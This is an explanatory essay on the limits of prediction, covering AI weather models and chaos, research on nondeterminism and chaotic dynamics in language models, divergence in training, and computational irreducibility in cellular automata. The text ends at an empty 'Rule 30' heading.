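AI models trained on past weather now make better forecasts than physics-based models, but they haven't greatly extended how far ahead forecasts are useful. The European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts has run its own AI model operationally since February 2025. *Forecast performance 2025* (Haiden and Chevallier) reports that the model's errors several days ahead are typically 5–15% smaller than those of the centre's physics-based model. *Evaluation of ECMWF forecasts* (Haiden, Janousek and colleagues, 2025) finds that, for large-scale patterns in the upper air, AI forecasts reach about eight hours further ahead than physics-based forecasts of the same accuracy.

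Paul (2026), in *New weather model may finally offer a reliable six-week forecast*, reports on an attempt to forecast six weeks ahead, but notes that the most trusted models are rarely accurate beyond two. How surprising a six-week forecast would be depends on what it predicts. Predicting whether a whole week will be warmer than usual is much easier than predicting the temperature on one afternoon.

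Vonich and Hakim challenge the two-week limit more directly. Using data from 2020, they repeatedly adjusted the starting state given to Google DeepMind's GraphCast model to make its forecasts match the weather that followed. The adjustments were about as large as the usual errors in estimates of the atmosphere's state. Forecasts from 61 starting states tuned this way remained useful for 27.5 days by a common standard, a correlation of 0.6 between forecast and actual departures from the seasonal norm. Some statistically significant skill lasted for 33 days.

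This doesn't give anyone a month-long forecast, because nobody can tune a starting state to weather that hasn't happened yet. It also may not reveal much about the atmosphere. When Vonich and Hakim gave tuned starting states to another AI model, Pangu-Weather, the four-day forecast error fell by 21%, compared with 62% in GraphCast. Pangu-Weather couldn't use all of the tuned information, which explains part of the difference, but some of the tuning probably compensated for GraphCast's faults.

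GraphCast also doesn't reproduce the fast growth of small errors that is supposed to cause the two-week limit on weather forecasts. Vonich and Hakim reply that their forecasts matched the real atmosphere, not just another run of the model, so small-scale errors may affect large-scale weather only weakly. I think the experiment doesn't settle this, because a model can follow a known sequence of weather from carefully chosen starting conditions without being as sensitive as the atmosphere to changes in those conditions.

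Hassanzadeh and colleagues found that AI weather models are chaotic, but small errors in them typically grow at the same rate whatever their size. The horizon formula therefore describes these models better than it describes the atmosphere. In GraphCast, for example, Vonich and Hakim measured a doubling time of about a day, so an error a thousand times smaller would take about ten days longer to reach a given size.

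Hassanzadeh and colleagues explain this by coarse-graining, which means merging many detailed states into one simpler state. Training data for AI weather models leave out small, fast features, so the models learn the average effect of these features without learning how errors in them grow. To test this, the researchers trained 12 networks of the same design on a later model of Lorenz's, with 8 slow variables and 256 fast ones. A network trained only on the slow variables, at widely spaced times, forecast them about seven times better than one trained on the complete data. Its Lyapunov exponent for the slow variables was about an eighth of the true value, while the network trained on the complete data reproduced the true exponents fairly well.

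Hassanzadeh and colleagues found a similar pattern in Pangu-Weather, which has separate networks for different time steps. Forecasts made in 24-hour steps were useful for 9.3 days, and small errors grew slowly. Forecasts made in one-hour steps were useful for only 2.0 days, and the smallest errors grew fastest. This is weaker evidence than the controlled experiment, because the one-hour network has to run 24 times to cover a day and can add new errors each time. They don't claim that the one-hour network shows the real butterfly effect.

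Newer AI weather models produce many possible forecasts instead of one, and the spread between them is meant to show how uncertain the forecast is. *Butterfly Effect and the Kinetic Energy Cascade in Probabilistic Machine Learning* (Chen, Oskarsson and colleagues, 2026) tested four of these models from a single starting date. In all four, the differences between forecasts moved to larger scales over time, as they should. But at scales of about 400 km, one model, NeuralGCM, started with less than a tenth of a physics-based model's spread and didn't show the expected rapid growth. The other three started with about the maximum spread possible at that scale, so they had little room to show such growth. A model can evidently forecast well while poorly representing how small errors grow.

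### Weather and climate

Climate is the long-run statistics of weather, so we can predict it without knowing the weather on any particular day, provided we know how outside conditions, such as sunlight and greenhouse gases, will change those statistics. In Lorenz's 1963 model, for example, the number 28 in the second equation represents the strength of the heating. If we lower it to 10, nearly every trajectory settles into one of two steady circulations, and we can work this out without forecasting any of the chaotic motion. stadolf.eth contrasts our inability to predict rain two weeks ahead with 50 years of accurate projections of global warming.

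Statistical predictions that are accurate under familiar conditions can still fail under new ones. Hassanzadeh and colleagues note that AI climate models can closely reproduce the statistics of the detailed simulations they were trained on. But simplified models trained on data with missing variables have failed to predict how a system responds when outside conditions change.

### What chaos adds to unpredictability

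Werndl asks how chaotic systems are unpredictable in a way that other deterministic systems are not. She argues that the usual answers either apply to some non-chaotic systems or leave out some chaotic ones.

In a chaotic system, no initial accuracy short of perfection keeps a forecast good forever, but this is also true of some systems that are not chaotic. If two runners circle a track at constant, slightly different speeds, they will eventually be on opposite sides of it, however close their speeds are.

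The most popular answer is that errors grow exponentially or very fast. But they also do so under the rule x → 2x, which simply sends numbers off towards infinity. Adding the condition that the system stays within bounds doesn't satisfy Werndl, because some systems that researchers call chaotic are unbounded, and because errors in chaotic systems can shrink for a time. (The second objection has less force against definitions that require exponential separation only typically or on average.)

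The philosopher Peter Smith pointed instead to a combination of large-scale order and small-scale disorder, as in Lorenz's model, where we can predict the attractor but not the system's position on it. Werndl replies that many chaotic systems have no such attractor, including the logistic map above, whose trajectories range over the whole interval. She also describes a non-chaotic system with the same combination, in which every trajectory outside a disc approaches circular motion within it. She rejects defining chaos by the algorithmic complexity of trajectories, because some systems without sensitivity to initial conditions meet that definition too.

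Werndl's own answer starts from a property called mixing. In a mixing system, any bundle of starting states eventually spreads through the available states like a drop of ink in a glass of water. Suppose B is an event we want to predict and A is something we learned n steps earlier. As n grows, the probability of B given A approaches the probability of B without that information. Werndl concludes that the new feature of chaos is that all sufficiently old information of this kind is practically irrelevant for predicting any event to any precision.

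Suppose we know the starting value of the logistic map to within an interval of width 0.001, and want to know whether a later value will be below 1/4. For the first few steps, this can be enough to tell. After 20 steps, the probability is within 0.001 of one third whichever interval we started with, and one third is the probability we would have given without any measurement. By contrast, the runners' speeds never change, so an old measurement of speed remains informative.

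Werndl's answer depends on defining chaos as mixing, and she acknowledges that researchers don't agree on a definition. Mixing systems need not have a positive Lyapunov exponent, so her definition admits some systems that the exponential one excludes. A forecaster also can't use her answer to work out how old a measurement must be to become irrelevant, though the exponent and the horizon formula give an estimate. But her answer explains why forecasts of chaotic systems become statistical. Once a measurement is irrelevant, the best remaining forecast is the share of time the system spends in each state.

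## Chaos measured in language models

A language model writes one token, a word or part of a word, at a time. It gives every possible next token a score, converts the scores into probabilities, picks a token and adds it to the text. A setting called temperature controls how random the choice is. At temperature zero the model always picks the token with the highest score, which is known as greedy decoding. The same prompt should then always produce the same text, but in practice it often doesn't.

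Several research groups have studied whether this is chaos, and the answer depends on which part of the process counts as the dynamical system. How much it matters is a separate question, because two of a model's answers can use different words and mean the same thing.

### How one prompt gets two answers

Computers round the result of almost every operation, so a sum can depend on the order of the additions. Suppose a machine keeps three significant digits. Adding 0.4 to 100 gives 100.4, which rounds to 100, and adding another 0.4 gives 100 again. But adding the two 0.4s first gives 0.8, and adding that to 100 gives 100.8, which rounds to 101. Language models compute very long sums, and graphics chips split each one into blocks, add up each block and then combine the results.

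How a chip splits a sum can depend on how many requests it is processing. Companies that run language models group requests from different users into batches, and the batch size changes with traffic. Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* identified changing batch size as the main reason the output varies. Willison (2025) quotes the lab's finding that a model's calculation usually contains no step where parallel operations could finish in an unpredictable order, which was a popular older explanation. Other users' requests are in effect part of the starting state, and a person sending a prompt can't see them.

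Rounding differences usually have no effect on the text, because the most probable token is usually well ahead of the others. When two tokens are nearly tied for first, rounding can change which one is chosen. *Stochastic CHAOS* (2026) gives the example of a sentence continuing with "eggs" in one run and "butter" in another. The chosen word becomes part of the input for every later token, so the two texts can differ completely from that point.

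Answers to the same prompt can also differ very little. Chugh's *Batch-Invariant Kernels* describes a test by Thinking Machines Lab that ran one prompt, about the physicist Richard Feynman, 1,000 times at temperature zero. All the answers were identical for the first 102 tokens, then 992 continued with "Queens, New York" and 8 with "New York City". Both are correct, since Queens is part of New York City.

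Accuracy can change too. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) compared greedy decoding under 12 combinations of chip type, number of chips and batch size. With a 16-bit number format, which keeps two or three significant digits, one reasoning model's accuracy on the AIME 2024 mathematics exam had a standard deviation of up to 9 percentage points, or just under three of the exam's 30 problems. With 32-bit numbers, which keep about seven digits, the variation almost disappeared.

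### Repeatable output and its cost

Engineers can remove this source of variation by making the chip split every sum in the same way, whatever the batch size. Thinking Machines Lab published code for this in September 2025. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) describes how developers built it into SGLang, a program for running language models. In tests of 50 trials each with Qwen3-8B, a model with 8 billion parameters, the normal mode gave up to 18 different outputs, while the deterministic mode gave only one in every test.

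Responses took about 34% longer on average in the deterministic mode and 61.5% longer in Thinking Machines Lab's own version. LMSYS therefore recommended the mode mainly for debugging and for experiments that need to be exactly repeatable. The mode also works above temperature zero, because fixing the random seed makes the random choices repeatable.

A deterministic model gives the same output whenever it gets the same prompt, but a small change to the prompt, such as an added comma, may lead to a very different answer.

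### Rounding errors inside the network

In *Numerical Instability and Chaos*, Islam, Villarreal and colleagues (2026) studied how rounding affects a single pass through the network. Each token of a prompt enters the network as an embedding, a vector of several thousand numbers. The researchers made tiny changes to the embeddings and measured how far these moved the network's final internal state, from which the network computes the token scores. They tested Llama-3.1-8B on 100 prompts from each of two test sets, and GPT-OSS-20B on 10 from each.

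Islam and colleagues found three regimes, which they call constant, chaotic and signal-dominated. In the constant regime, the smallest changes vanished in rounding and left the output exactly as it was. For one prompt, this happened up to a size of about 10⁻¹⁰. In the chaotic regime, slightly larger changes set off different rounding errors, which grew through the layers and made the output jump by an amount that hardly depended on the direction of the original change. In the signal-dominated regime, much larger changes, such as 0.1, outweighed the rounding errors, and the output responded more as calculus predicts. Higher precision moved the boundaries between the regimes to smaller changes but didn't remove them.

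Instability was measured by increasing a change in minute steps and dividing each movement of the output by the step size. The median was exactly zero for both models on both test sets, while the mean ranged from about 260,000 to 8.8 million. Most steps had no effect, and a few caused small jumps that became enormous when divided by the step size. The largest reported drift over a whole series of steps was about 0.015, and the most likely token stayed clearly ahead of the second most likely. The large means are therefore not evidence that the model would have written anything different.

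Rounding did change which token the model chose when two were nearly tied. Islam and colleagues adjusted the embeddings of "The capital of France is" until two tokens had almost equal scores. They then tested a grid of points around this input, spaced 10⁻¹⁰ apart, and recorded which token scored highest at each. The top token differed in about 16% of neighbouring pairs. A straight boundary between the two tokens' regions would have given about 0.5% or less. But the researchers constructed this tie, so the 16% doesn't indicate how often ordinary prompts come close to one.

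This is probably not chaos in the sense of the previous section. A Lyapunov exponent describes growth over a long run, but a single pass has a fixed number of layers. The jumps also come from the arithmetic, not from the function the network is meant to compute. When Islam and colleagues averaged 100 slightly varied runs, the measured sensitivity fell from over 900 to about 600, close to the 615 they calculated from the network's derivatives.

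### Divergence in written reasoning

In *Chaos in reason*, Jaca, Török and Benedek (2026) followed complete texts from a 1.5-billion-parameter model that writes out its reasoning before it answers. They made many copies of a prompt, shifted the embeddings of each copy by a random vector of length at most 0.0005, and let the model continue each one with greedy decoding.

In about 90% of pairs, the two copies at first wrote the same tokens, and the difference between their internal states sometimes shrank. Then one copy chose a different token, and the texts quickly separated. Jaca and colleagues always saw large jumps instead of the smooth exponential growth of a standard chaotic system. An exponential curve generally fitted the data badly, so they also measured how many tokens passed before the texts first differed.

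The quiet period occurs because picking a token discards nearly all the information in the scores. If two copies give the same token the highest score, they both add it to their texts, even if their scores differ slightly. The original difference survives only because the model keeps using the altered prompt. Jaca and colleagues tested this by letting the model use only the most recent tokens. With a window of one token, the copies never diverged, and with very small windows they diverged almost at once. With medium-sized windows they stayed together, because the altered prompt left the window before any token had changed, and both copies were then in exactly the same state. With windows large enough to contain the prompt throughout, they diverged after a delay.

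This shows sensitivity to the starting state more clearly than chaos. Texts are discrete, so two different texts cannot be arbitrarily close, and the text alone has no Lyapunov exponent in the usual sense. The results on complete texts also come from one small model. The divergence did affect more than individual words, since it also appeared when the researchers compared vectors representing the meaning of whole sentences. But the distance between sentences doesn't show whether both copies reached the same final answer.

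### The soft-token loop

*Chaos and bifurcations in continuous language-model feedback* (Jones, 2026) studies a loop that, after each step, averages the embeddings of all possible next tokens, weighted by their probabilities, and uses this average as the next input instead of picking one token. If "tea" has a probability of 60% and "coffee" 40%, the next input is 0.6 times the embedding of "tea" plus 0.4 times that of "coffee". Some recent reasoning methods use such mixtures, known as soft tokens.

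In Jones's loop, the model reads a fixed prompt followed by a single soft token x. It computes scores z(x), and the next soft token is F(x):

```
p = softmax(z(x) / T)
F(x) = p₁e₁ + p₂e₂ + ... + pₙeₙ
```

Softmax is the standard formula for turning scores into probabilities, T is the temperature, and e₁ to eₙ are the embeddings of the n tokens in the vocabulary. In Qwen2.5-0.5B, the model Jones studied most closely, each embedding has 896 numbers and n is 151,936. Each new soft token replaces the previous one, so the model's input stays the same length.

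The soft-token loop is useful because its states vary continuously, so the standard tools for studying chaos apply to it. Its states are also bounded, because a weighted average of embeddings always stays within the region the embeddings enclose. In ordinary text generation, the model instead adds one definite token at a time to a growing text, and Jones doesn't claim that this process is chaotic in the same sense.

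The derivative of F determines whether small differences grow. It is the product of three factors: 1/T, the response of the network's final internal state to its input, and the covariance of the embeddings under the probabilities p. The covariance is large when tokens with very different embeddings each have a substantial probability. With only two tokens, it is proportional to p(1 − p), where p is now the probability of one of them. This product is 0.25 when the tokens are tied and about 0.01 when one has a probability of 99%.

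Jones proves that at a high enough temperature, 1/T is so small that every starting state approaches the same fixed point. At a low temperature, one token usually has nearly all the probability and the covariance is close to zero. In four long series of runs, chaos appeared only at temperatures between about 0.6 and 1.9.

Jones also varied the loop by steering, which means adding a fixed vector to the model's internal state. The main steering vector was the average difference between the model's states on philosophical sentences and on neutral ones. Random vectors also produced chaos, so the chaos didn't depend on the philosophical content.

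To identify chaos, Jones ran each loop for 300 steps, then followed it for another 300 alongside a copy displaced by 10⁻⁶. After every step, the program measured how much the gap had grown and reset it to 10⁻⁶. The average logarithm of this growth estimates the Lyapunov exponent. A loop counted as chaotic if the exponent was above 0.001 and the loop had no repeating cycle of 32 steps or fewer. By this test, 30% of the combinations of temperature and steering on one detailed map were chaotic. Jones ran a random sample of these for 100,000 steps, and 74% stayed chaotic. Most of the others eventually settled into a cycle, so passing the test doesn't prove that a loop will stay chaotic forever.

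Chaos appeared without steering in 11 of 14 models that Jones tested on regular grids of temperatures, and with steering in a model with 70 billion parameters. A model with a different design, which activates only part of its network for each token, settled down where similar models were chaotic.

Jones then ran 192 chaotic loops and 192 periodic ones twice, changing only how the program grouped them into batches. The most probable tokens eventually differed between the two runs in 173 of the chaotic loops but only 7 of the periodic ones. Runs with batches of the same shape were identical to the last bit. The gaps between runs also grew at about the rate the exponents implied. With an exponent of 0.3 per step, for example, a rounding error of one part in 10¹⁶ takes about 107 steps to reach 1%.

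This contrast between chaotic and periodic loops depends on high precision. Jones used 64-bit numbers, but language models often run with 16-bit ones. With a 16-bit format, nearly all the loops separated within a step or two, including the periodic ones.

A chaotic state doesn't always produce irregular text. Along one line of settings, Jones found 182 chaotic loops, and in 65 of them the most probable token followed an exactly repeating pattern for all 2,000 steps measured. The probabilities kept changing without repeating, but never enough to break the pattern. Someone who read only the text would think these loops were periodic.

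### Forecasts and proofs about the loop

Jones was also able to forecast some of the loop's behaviour. At certain settings, for example, the most probable tokens repeat " is it" forever. As the steering gets stronger, this stable cycle meets an unstable one and both vanish. Just beyond that point, the loop still lingers near the place where the cycle used to be, and repeats " is it" many times before it moves away. If u measures the position along the slow direction and ε is how far the steering has passed the critical strength, one circuit of the old cycle changes u approximately as follows:

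```
new u = u + aε + bu²
```

For this cycle, a is about −4.83 and b about −25.4. Both come from the network's derivatives, with no fitting to observed runs. When ε is positive, aε and bu² are both negative, so u keeps moving, but very slowly near zero. At ε = 0.00001, the formula predicts that crossing the slow region takes 71 circuits, and the network took 71.

Jones then tested the method at four new places where a cycle vanishes, and fixed the forecasts before running the loops. A version of the formula that treats the motion as continuous was within one circuit of the result in 42 of 48 cases. All six misses occurred at one place, where the loop crossed the slow region 3–5% faster than predicted. In the first 24 cases, this version was only the secondary forecast. The primary forecast, which applied the formula one circuit at a time, was within one circuit of the result in 23 of them.

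For three cycles, Jones also used interval arithmetic to prove facts about the complete network. This method replaces each number with a range that certainly contains it. For example, a computer that stores 1/3 as "between 0.333 and 0.334" can calculate that twice the number lies between 0.666 and 0.668. Jones applied this method to every layer of the model, over tiny boxes around the states of each cycle. This proved that, in each case, exactly one cycle passes through the boxes and all states close enough to it move towards it.

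One of these cycles has eight steps. The other two, with two and three steps, exist at the same temperature and steering strength, so the same loop can settle into different behaviour depending on where it starts. Jones also proved that the most probable tokens repeat " is it" in the two-step cycle and a blank line followed by "The existence" in the three-step cycle. Each proof holds however long the loop runs.

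But the proofs cover very few starting states. Jones proved that every state within 2⁻⁶⁸¹ of the two-step cycle approaches it, but 64-bit numbers are far too coarse to resolve that distance there. Jones didn't prove which cycle the loop reaches from its usual start. The proofs are also about the exact mathematical map, whereas any ordinary run of the program rounds its numbers.

### Different words and different answers

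Jones also measured how often changing the batch size alters a model's final answer. With ordinary greedy decoding, Qwen2.5-7B solved 89% of 256 school mathematics problems, and changing the batch size altered 2.3% of its answers, or about six. With a method that feeds back soft tokens, changing the batch size altered 21% of the answers, but the model solved at most 30% of the problems. Many of the altered answers were wrong both before and after the change, and only 6.2% of all answers switched between correct and incorrect.

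Three reasoning models solved 74–90% of the problems with soft tokens, and 10–22% of their answers changed when they instead generated ordinary tokens with some randomness. No answer changed in the 477 cases where the model finished both runs within the length limit. This doesn't prove that finished reasoning is stable, because 17% of one model's answers still changed when Jones reran it with a higher limit.

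Chaos in the soft-token loop didn't predict mistakes in ordinary answers either. Jones had Qwen2.5-7B multiply 4,000 pairs of two-digit numbers. Its accuracy was 7.1 percentage points lower on prompts that made the loop chaotic, but the gap all but vanished after Jones accounted for the difficulty of the problems (0.15 points in favour of the chaotic prompts, 95% confidence interval −1.4 to 1.7).

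These results suggest that rounding changes a model's wording much more often than its answers, and that answers change mostly when the model is unsure or runs out of space. But they all come from mathematics problems, where it is easy to tell whether two answers agree. A rounding difference could in principle turn a refusal into compliance if the model were almost equally likely to give either, but there is little evidence on how often this happens. Islam and colleagues used a test set of harmful requests but report no refusal rates. Jones tested no safety property, and warns that instability is neither misalignment nor evidence of it.

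### Training runs that diverge

Training is also a dynamical system. Its state is the full list of the network's weights, the adjustable numbers that determine what it computes, and each training step changes them. Kwok, Altıntaş and colleagues (2025), in *The Butterfly Effect*, trained pairs of small image-recognition networks whose starting weights were identical except for a tiny change to one network. They trained both on the same data in the same order, with no other source of randomness. Changing a single starting weight was enough to produce a different trained network.

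To check that the difference was real, the researchers gradually blended the weights of one finished network into those of the other. The blends in between worked much worse than either network, whereas they should have worked about as well if the two were essentially the same solution. Two networks can also look different merely because equivalent parts are in a different order, but rearranging the parts to match didn't improve the blends.

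The sensitivity faded quickly. The same small changes had much less effect when the researchers made them just 0.5% of the way through training. Halfway through, only very large changes, about a tenth the size of the network's initial weights, made a measurable difference. The distance between the two networks didn't grow exponentially, so training was very sensitive early on but not chaotic in the standard sense.

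The paired networks reached similar overall accuracy even though they had learned different functions. Averaging two networks' outputs generally improved accuracy more when their internal representations differed more. A forecaster might therefore predict a network's accuracy well without knowing which images it will get wrong.

Language models usually go through a long initial training and then a shorter one, called fine-tuning, on a specific task. Networks that have completed the first stage are generally much less sensitive to small changes than new ones, but more initial training doesn't always reduce sensitivity further. When Kwok and colleagues fine-tuned versions of the model BERT on two language-understanding tasks, the version with the most initial training was the most sensitive. They also found that longer initial training could increase sensitivity in a larger model, OLMo, when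 they fine-tuned it on mathematics problems.

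## Computational irreducibility and the absence of shortcuts

Forecasts of a chaotic system fail because nobody knows the starting state exactly. If a system is computationally irreducible, even a forecaster who knew the starting state exactly would have no way to get the answer substantially faster than by running the system.

### Wolfram's argument

Wolfram (1985), in *Undecidability and Intractability in Theoretical Physics*, introduced computational irreducibility by comparing the forecaster with the system. Physicists often find shortcuts, such as a formula that gives the position of an ideal pendulum at any time without following its earlier swings. Wolfram suggested that shortcuts work when the forecaster's computations are more sophisticated than the system's. But a computer is itself a physical system, and he argued that it can determine its own future only by going through it. He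 concluded that no general shortcut exists for any system that can act as a universal computer, because no forecaster could build anything with more computational power.

Wolfram applied this to cellular automata. Asking for the value of a cell at step t requires only the rule, the starting row and the digits of t. Answering takes about as long as reading the question for simple automata, but he argued that it takes exponentially longer for a universal one.

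The argument from universality can at most rule out a shortcut that works for all programs. An individual run of a universal system can still have an obvious shortcut, as when a universal computer runs the program described earlier that counts to 2³⁰⁰ − 1. Wolfram also claimed that irreducible processes are common in nature, but he presented this as the thesis of his paper and didn't prove it.

### Four classes and a conjecture

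Wolfram sorted cellular automata into four classes by what they do from typical starting rows. Tabatabaei Ghomi (2022), in *Setting the Demons Loose*, gives these examples:

| Class | Typical behaviour | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Every cell ends up with the same value | Rule 250 |
| 2 | The row settles into a simple repeating pattern | Rule 108 |
| 3 | The pattern looks random | Rule 90 |
| 4 | The pattern mixes order and disorder | Rule 110 |

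Automata in the first two classes are predictable once they settle down. Wolfram expected class 4 automata to be universal in general, and most class 3 automata to be irreducible even if they are not universal.

Rule 90 shows why he needed the word "most", because its patterns can look random and still have a shortcut. Under this rule, a cell becomes 1 if its two neighbours differ and 0 if they match. After two steps, the middle cell's influence cancels out, so the new value depends only on whether the cells two places to the left and right differed at the start. The same cancellation happens whenever the number of steps is a power of 2. After 1,024 steps, a cell is 1 exactly when the cells 1,024 places to its left and right differed at the start. After 1,030 steps (1,024 + 4 + 2), a cell is 1 exactly when an odd number of eight particular starting cells were 1s.

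In his 2002 book, *A New Kind of Science*, Wolfram derived irreducibility from his Principle of Computational Equivalence. Tabatabaei Ghomi takes the relevant part of the principle to be that any process is universal unless it settles into a constant or oscillating pattern. Rule 90 appears to conflict with that version. Wolfram's own wording covers "almost all" processes that are not obviously simple, which allows exceptions but makes the principle harder to test. The Wolfram Institute's *Can AI Solve Science?* argues that the computations of natural systems, people and AIs are all "at most equivalent in their sophistication", so no forecaster can systematically jump ahead of the system being predicted.

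The principle is a conjecture. The best evidence for it is that some extremely simple systems, including Rule 110, are universal. *A repeating sequence of simple rules creates a universal computer* (Noronha, 2026) reproduced Rule 110 by alternating three trivial, left-right symmetric rules along the row. From random starting rows, this arrangement settled into Rule 110's behaviour more than 90% of the time. But researchers have proved universality for only a few cellular automata, and even proving it for every complicated-looking system wouldn't show that any particular run lacks a shortcut.

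### What a shortcut is

Tabatabaei Ghomi explains shortcuts with a problem about bacteria. One bacterium divides into two, each of those divides into two, and so on, and none of them die. Here are three ways to calculate how many there are after n generations:

| Method | Number of steps | Steps for 40 generations |
|---|---|---|
| A. In each generation, add 1 for every bacterium present | 2ⁿ − 1 | About 1.1 trillion |
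| B. In each generation, double the total | n | 40 |
| C. Calculate 2ⁿ by repeated squaring | On the order of log n | 6 |

For 40 generations, method C squares 2 to get 4, then keeps squaring to get 16, 256, 65,536 and 2³². It then multiplies 2³² by 256, which is 2⁸, to get 2⁴⁰.

Method B is a shortcut for method A because it does much less work in each generation, though it still goes through every one. Method C is a shortcut for both because it skips most of the generations. The mathematician Rudy Rucker seems to have understood irreducibility as the absence of a formula that jumps straight to the answer, but as Tabatabaei Ghomi points out, method A would still have method B as a shortcut if method C didn't exist.

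The table counts each addition or multiplication as one step, however long the numbers are. A Turing machine handles one digit at a time. Since 2ⁿ has about 0.3n decimal digits, no method on a Turing machine can even write the answer in log n steps.

### Why "as many steps" is ambiguous

Wolfram's 2002 definition has the same problem. He calls a system irreducible if nobody can predict it "except by going through as many steps of computation" as the system does. Tabatabaei Ghomi objects that Wolfram never explains what "as many steps" means. The number of steps depends on the machine and the program, though several theorems limit how much it can vary.

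One of these, the linear speed-up theorem, shows that constant factors in running time mean little. If a Turing machine takes f(n) steps on inputs of length n, then for any positive ε, another machine computes the same result in εf(n) + n steps. The second machine uses a larger alphabet, in which one symbol stands for a block of the old ones, so each of its steps replaces many of the original steps.

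Something similar works for cellular automata. Two steps of Rule 30 depend on five cells, so a program with a 32-entry table can advance a row two steps at a time. A table for k steps has 2²ᵏ⁺¹ entries. *Fast Simulation of Cellular Automata by Self-Composition* (Natal and Al-saadi, 2024) shows that using larger tables for longer runs cuts the time needed to reach row n from order n² to order n²/log n, assuming that the computer can look up any table entry in one step. The method works for every one-dimensional cellular automaton, so none of them is irreducible if "as many steps" is taken literally. The saving is tiny in practice. A table for 27 steps of Rule 30 would fill 4.5 petabytes, and the program using it would need about 60 years to overtake a well-written ordinary one.

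Extra tapes can save more. To check whether a string of length n reads the same backwards, a machine with one tape has to carry symbols back and forth between the two ends, which takes on the order of n² steps. With a second tape, it can copy the string and compare the copies in opposite directions, which takes on the order of n steps. Adding tapes can't give much more than this quadratic speedup, because anything a machine with several tapes does in f(n) steps, some one-tape machine can do in about f(n)².

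The limit for universal machines is much tighter. Zwirn and Delahaye show that nobody can speed up a universal Turing machine by more than a factor on the order of log² n. Their argument combines two facts:

- A universal machine with several tapes can imitate any other machine with a slowdown of only about log n.
- By the time hierarchy theorem, some problems are solvable in slightly more than f(n) log n steps but not in f(n) steps.

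The universal machine can therefore solve one of these problems in slightly more than f(n) log² n steps. A speed-up larger than log² n would reduce this to f(n), which is impossible. This proves that shortcuts are limited for a machine that has to run every program, but it doesn't identify any particular program that lacks a shortcut.

### Zwirn and Delahaye's definition

Zwirn and Delahaye wanted a definition of computational irreducibility that could apply to one cellular automaton started from a single 1. They considered programs that compute row n for every n, because a program for only one row could simply print it.

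They rejected several simpler definitions. Under one, an automaton is irreducible if describing row n takes more information than describing n itself. But an automaton that just adds a 1 at each end of the row can meet that condition. Another used logical depth, which is roughly the time the shortest program for a string takes to produce it. This fails when the output at each step is a single 0 or 1, because a short program can print either one immediately, even if working out which to print is hard.

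Wolfram's idea also suggests that a forecaster has to go through the same states as the system. Zwirn and Delahaye found this too strict, because a program might keep slightly altered data at every step and correct only the final result. It would then go through different states without taking a shortcut. They therefore allow for programs that approximately follow the simulation.

Let T(n) be the time taken by the most efficient program that writes out all the rows in order up to row n. A program approximates the simulation if:

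1. on its way to row n, it writes down data r₁, r₂, r₃ and so on, in order, for all the earlier rows;
2. a single fixed program P can turn each rᵢ into row i; and
3. as n grows, the time P needs for row n becomes negligible compared with T(n)/n, the average time per row in the simulation.

The automaton is irreducible if every program that computes row n for all n approximates the simulation in this sense.

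Therefore, no program can be faster than the simulation by more than a constant factor. If we pause any program that computes row n each time it has written some rᵢ, and run P to write out row i, the result is a full simulation, which takes at least about T(n). The pauses take up a negligible part of that time, so the original program must also take at least about T(n).

The definition allows fewer approximate paths than it seems to. Simulating Rule 30 takes on the order of n² steps, or n per row, so P has to finish in far fewer than n steps. But row n has 2n + 1 cells, and P can't write that many in that time. For example, a program could run Rule 30 using the letters a and b instead of 0 and 1, and translate only the last row. This program takes no shortcut, yet it doesn't count as approximating the simulation, because P would have to rewrite every cell. Taken literally, the definition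 therefore excludes Rule 30 and every other automaton that takes n² steps to simulate. This problem doesn't arise if the question is about only one cell in each row, because P then has to write only one digit. Zwirn and Delahaye's general definition allows such questions, since it covers any function from whole numbers to whole numbers.

They left open the problem of proving an explicit example irreducible. Their candidates include Rule 30, Rule 110 and the number 2ⁿ written in base 10. We can rule out 2ⁿ because repeated squaring with a fast multiplication method reaches it in roughly n log n digit operations, while writing out 2, 4, 8 and so on up to 2ⁿ takes about 0.15n² digits.

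Even a proof of irreducibility in this sense would not rule out useful predictions. Tabatabaei Ghomi notes that such definitions compare growth rates, which are a poor guide to speed on short runs. For example, a wasteful version of method B can be slower than method A for the first ten generations. The definition also ignores constant factors, so a system could be irreducible even if a program always predicted it 1,000 times faster than the simulation.

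Whether a system counts as irreducible depends on the definition. *Computational Irreducibility as the Foundation of Agency* (2025) calls a system irreducible if, for almost all starting states, predicting step t takes time at least proportional to t. If predicting means writing out the whole row, Rule 90 is irreducible for finite starting patterns, because the pattern widens at every step and writing out row t therefore takes time at least proportional to t.

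### What is known about Rule 110

Cook proved that Rule 110 is universal, but in his construction it could take exponentially longer than the Turing machine it imitated. In 2006, Neary and Woods showed that Rule 110 can imitate a Turing machine with only a polynomial slowdown.

Predicting the value of a given cell in Rule 110 after t steps is complete for the class P, when the forecaster may take time up to a fixed power of t. If a huge number of processors working in parallel could always answer this question in time bounded by a power of log t, they could do the same for every problem in P. Most theorists doubt that this is possible, but nobody has proved that it isn't.

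The time hierarchy theorem gives an unconditional result, because Rule 110 imitates Turing machines efficiently. When the number of steps t is written in digits, no algorithm can predict every cell from every starting row in time bounded by a fixed power of the question's length. This supports Wolfram's 1985 claim that answering can take exponentially longer than reading the question. But it doesn't show that prediction takes as many steps as simulation, or rule out a much faster method that cuts the time from the order of t² to the order of t.

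Like Cook's proof, these results say nothing about Rule 110 started from a single 1.

### Hashlife

John Conway's Game of Life is a universal cellular automaton on a two-dimensional grid. A dead cell becomes live if exactly three of its eight neighbours are live, and a live cell survives if two or three are. *Conways game of life as an analogue to a habitable world* (2024) argues that, because the game is universal, the only way to find generation 10,000 is to compute every generation before it.

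Many patterns in Conway's Game of Life can be predicted without simulating every generation. A glider, for example, is a group of five live cells that moves one cell diagonally every four generations, so on an otherwise empty grid it will be 2,500 cells further along the diagonal after 10,000 generations.

The programmer Bill Gosper published a much more general shortcut in 1984, now known as Hashlife. Influence spreads by at most one cell per generation, so a square of 1,024 by 1,024 cells determines what its central 512-by-512 square will look like 256 generations later. Hashlife works this out once and stores the result. Whenever the same square appears again, at any place or time, the program looks up the answer instead of recalculating it. It builds the results for large squares from those for smaller ones, so it can reuse work at every scale.

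Hashlife can jump ahead billions of generations in seconds on patterns with enough repetition. These include some patterns that engineers built to do computations, because they repeat the same few components many times. But as Natal and Al-saadi note, Hashlife performs poorly on chaotic patterns, where few squares recur. The Game of Life is universal whether or not Hashlife runs it, so a forecaster can't tell from universality alone whether a given pattern has a shortcut.

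### Rule 30

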